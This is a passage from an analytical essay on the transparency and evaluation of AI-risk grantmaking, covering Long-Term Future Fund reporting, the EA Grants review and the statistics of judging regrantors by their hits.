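Publishing reasons, as on grantmaking.ai, lets other people spot mistakes, but it also tempts grantmakers to leave out the most important ones. A former guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund has said that when the fund rejected a project after seriously considering it, the reason was usually doubt about the applicant's fit for the work. "She rarely finishes things" may be the real reason for a refusal, but publishing it could damage her career, and it might be wrong. Reviewers also expect to deal with applicants again, perhaps as colleagues or when the applicants review their projects.

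Grantees often want privacy too. In the 16 months to April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked it not to publish reports about them (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). Over the next 11 months it paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million, and 25 grantees asked for anonymity (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). Another 13 wanted no public report at all, according to the version on a discussion forum, *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*. About a quarter of the grantees in that period therefore limited what donors could learn. Some may have had good reasons, such as an employer who didn't know they were planning to leave.

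These payout reports described some grants in detail and listed most of the others. The one for the period to March 2024 seems to have been the last, although the fund continued for more than two years. When an earlier report came out late, the head of EA Funds said that writing reports took time away from making grants. It did, but even at an hour per grant, reporting on the 141 grants would have taken only about 13 hours a month. Without the reports, donors had to rely mostly on the fund's reputation, which was based increasingly on old grants.

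The fund's successor has promised to do better. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* commits it to regular public reports, initially every quarter, with the first due before the end of 2026. They will cover response times and break grants down by cause, size and assessed impact. The totals will include private grants, but the reports won't name them. This is a sensible compromise, because donors can see how much money goes to private work even if they can't judge it. Regular reporting depends on the staff continuing to write reports when they are busy, but unlike their predecessors, they will work on the fund full-time.

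### The review of EA Grants

The frankest public account of a grant programme's failures concerns EA Grants. Nicole Ross took it over in December 2018, after 18 months in which staff had run it alongside other jobs. Ross (2019), in *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program*, describes five main problems:

- The programme had no well-organised records of applications, decisions or outstanding promises, and staff had sometimes promised grants verbally without full documentation.
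- Applicants didn't know how it differed from other funders.
- Some payments came very late, in at least one case about a year after the promise, which left recipients in difficult financial or career situations.
- Nobody consistently assessed what the grants had achieved.
- The programme told the public little about any of this.

Ross first gave the longest delay as six months, then corrected this after publication when she heard of the worse case. Publishing the review may therefore have uncovered something missing from the records. One reader disputed the second finding. He thought the Centre for Effective Altruism had clearly presented EA Grants as a major funder, then gave out much less than it had suggested, which misled applicants and other donors about how much money was available for new projects.

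The review was mostly about administration. Ross called the programme's record mixed, with some exciting grants, some promising ones, some with too little information to judge, and some that raised concerns. In a reply to a reader, she said a few had created or deepened risks without much benefit, but she didn't name them. She said that going into detail would take a lot of time. She was reviewing a programme she now ran, although the failures came before her time and she had little reason to hide them.

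Fixing the programme took most of Ross's first year. By the time of the review, staff routinely paid grants within a month of receiving correct bank details. Ross had also designed a process for assessing finished grants, but the programme had little chance to use it. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported in *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* (2020) that the programme had made 11 grants worth $199,862 in 2019 and early 2020 and was not considering new ones. Preventing the worst failures would have taken a complete list of promised grants and someone responsible for paying them, but no expertise in AI.

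### Who has checked past grants

No independent evaluation of AI risk grants made through any of these mechanisms appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Manifund's own staff reviewed its regrants and focused on successes.

The most useful outside check is older and covers a committee-run fund, the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2021 a researcher searched online for the results of 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The researcher left out five others because of conflicts of interest.

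| Outcome, compared with expectations | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful | 6 | 22% |
| As successful | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful | 3 | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Of the 17 grants with enough information to judge, 11 (65%) had done at least as well as expected. This is encouraging, but one person made the judgements from brief searches, and "as expected" means different things for a video channel and a research project. The count also gives every grant equal weight, so it would be the same if one grant had produced nearly all the value. The researcher kept most of the individual assessments private because a mistake could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

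The head of EA Funds welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that got enough votes on the discussion forum, whatever its conclusion. That would have kept the fund from choosing its own critics, though it would have rewarded reviews that readers liked.

Giving What We Can evaluates funds instead of individual grants, asking whether a fund is among the best places to donate within a cause. It recommended the Long-Term Future Fund in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), but noted limited access to information, conflicts of interest and its own lack of expertise in the field. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed re-evaluating the fund among its next priorities, but the fund closed first. Parikh says the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, so Giving What We Can can't apply the old recommendation to the new team.

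In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight possible funds and advisers working on catastrophic risks, but only one, which makes grants for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for evaluation. It plans to assess others in early 2027, including the Transformative AI Fund. Until it has the results, it will hold at least part, and possibly all, of the money donated to its own catastrophic-risk fund from October 2026 (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). Waiting makes sense if better information is coming soon, but it is a drawback for donors who think the next year of AI development is especially important.

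Some funders ask grantees what happened, as Alexander did in 2025. One pair of his grantees planned to build software for clinical trials but switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out, and later worked on a research paper at Anthropic. Alexander approves of the switch but wonders what the original project might have achieved. His update describes what they did, but the value of the grant depends on whether they would have moved to AI safety without it.

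At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager expected to check past grants mainly when the grantees applied again. This is efficient because the result affects a real decision. But people who fail and give up don't reapply, and neither do those who succeed and find a bigger funder, so the fund would have learned most about grantees between these extremes. Following up applicants who narrowly missed out would also be useful. If 50 of them did as well as 50 successful applicants, either the money made little difference or reviewers couldn't tell the groups apart. At two hours per person, the comparison would take 200 hours.

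GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, reviews some grants two to three years after making them and compares the results with its expectations. Twelve days after publishing its first two reviews, it found an error in one of its estimates, so it rechecked both reviews and published corrections, as it explains in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*. Funders of AI risk work can't count lives saved in the same way, but they could record what they expect from each grant and check it on a fixed date.

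### Telling skilled regrantors from lucky ones

Manifund argues that regranting is easier to expand than a foundation because it can find talented people and increase their budgets if they make good grants. In 2026, it plans to top up the budgets of regrantors who are making exciting grants. But Timaeus, its biggest success, took almost three years to prove itself, and a budget cycle lasts little more than a year, so the first top-ups must depend on which grants Manifund's staff find exciting.

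Waiting for results helps less than one might expect in telling good regrantors from ordinary ones. Suppose that 1 in 50 of an ordinary regrantor's grants is a major success, compared with 1 in 25 for a good regrantor. In the 2025 cycle, 13 regrantors made 146 grants, or about 11 each. Even if all 13 were ordinary, there would be a 95% chance of at least one major success among them, and almost a one in four chance that someone would have at least two and look exceptional through luck.

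A single hit is still some evidence. A good regrantor has a 36% chance of at least one hit in 11 grants, and an ordinary one has a 20% chance. If a donor initially thinks a regrantor is equally likely to be good or ordinary, seeing a hit would raise the chance of "good" from 50% to 64%, and seeing none would lower it to 44%. The donor should then expect a regrantor with a hit to find future hits only about 10% more often than the group's average. Giving that regrantor a larger budget could easily cancel out the advantage, since regrantors fund their best opportunities first.

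A donor would need to see about 450 grants from one regrantor to be reasonably sure whether that regrantor is good or ordinary. Over 450 grants, an ordinary regrantor would average 9 hits and a good one 18. If the donor promoted anyone with at least 15 hits, they would promote good regrantors about 80% of the time and ordinary ones about 4% of the time. Making 450 grants would take 50 years at the 2025 rate of about nine a year. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants in nine years, but its managers changed, so even that record doesn't measure one person's skill.

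Larger differences are easier to detect. If the good regrantor averaged one hit per 10 grants, about 40 grants would be enough, with at least three hits as the threshold for judging a regrantor good. Making those grants would take four and a half years, and the last ones might need three more to show results. The calculation treats all hits as equal, but if one is worth ten times as much as another, total value depends even more on luck.

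Donors have to give the money to somebody, so they can reasonably act on weaker evidence. The numbers support modest top-ups and fairly even budgets, with large increases only for regrantors whose skill is evident in other ways. A donor could assess that skill, for example, by asking independent experts to rate regrantors' written reasons without seeing their names or the grants' outcomes.

Another option is to count smaller successes, which are more common. In January 2024 a regrantor gave $190,000 to a project that paid consultants to write 3,600 questions about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons of mass destruction. According to Manifund, the questions became the standard test for researchers who try to remove such knowledge from AI models. Nobody knows how much this reduces the risk of a catastrophe, but it is easy to check whether outsiders use the questions.

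*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* applies a similar idea to AI safety projects. It considers whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will take a publicly documented action that involves a sacrifice and relies on a project's new work. For ControlAI, a campaign group, a serving member of a parliament would have to sign a public campaign statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, a leading AI company or a government institute would have to document that it used them in an official evaluation. Citations and social media attention don't count.

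If 30% of an ordinary regrantor's grants and 50% of a good one's passed such a test, about 40 grants would again be enough to tell them apart, even though the good regrantor is less than twice as successful. But the test is a poor measure of the value of some projects, including community resources and efforts to raise awareness. Regrantors who knew their budgets depended on the test would have a reason to avoid such projects, even useful ones.
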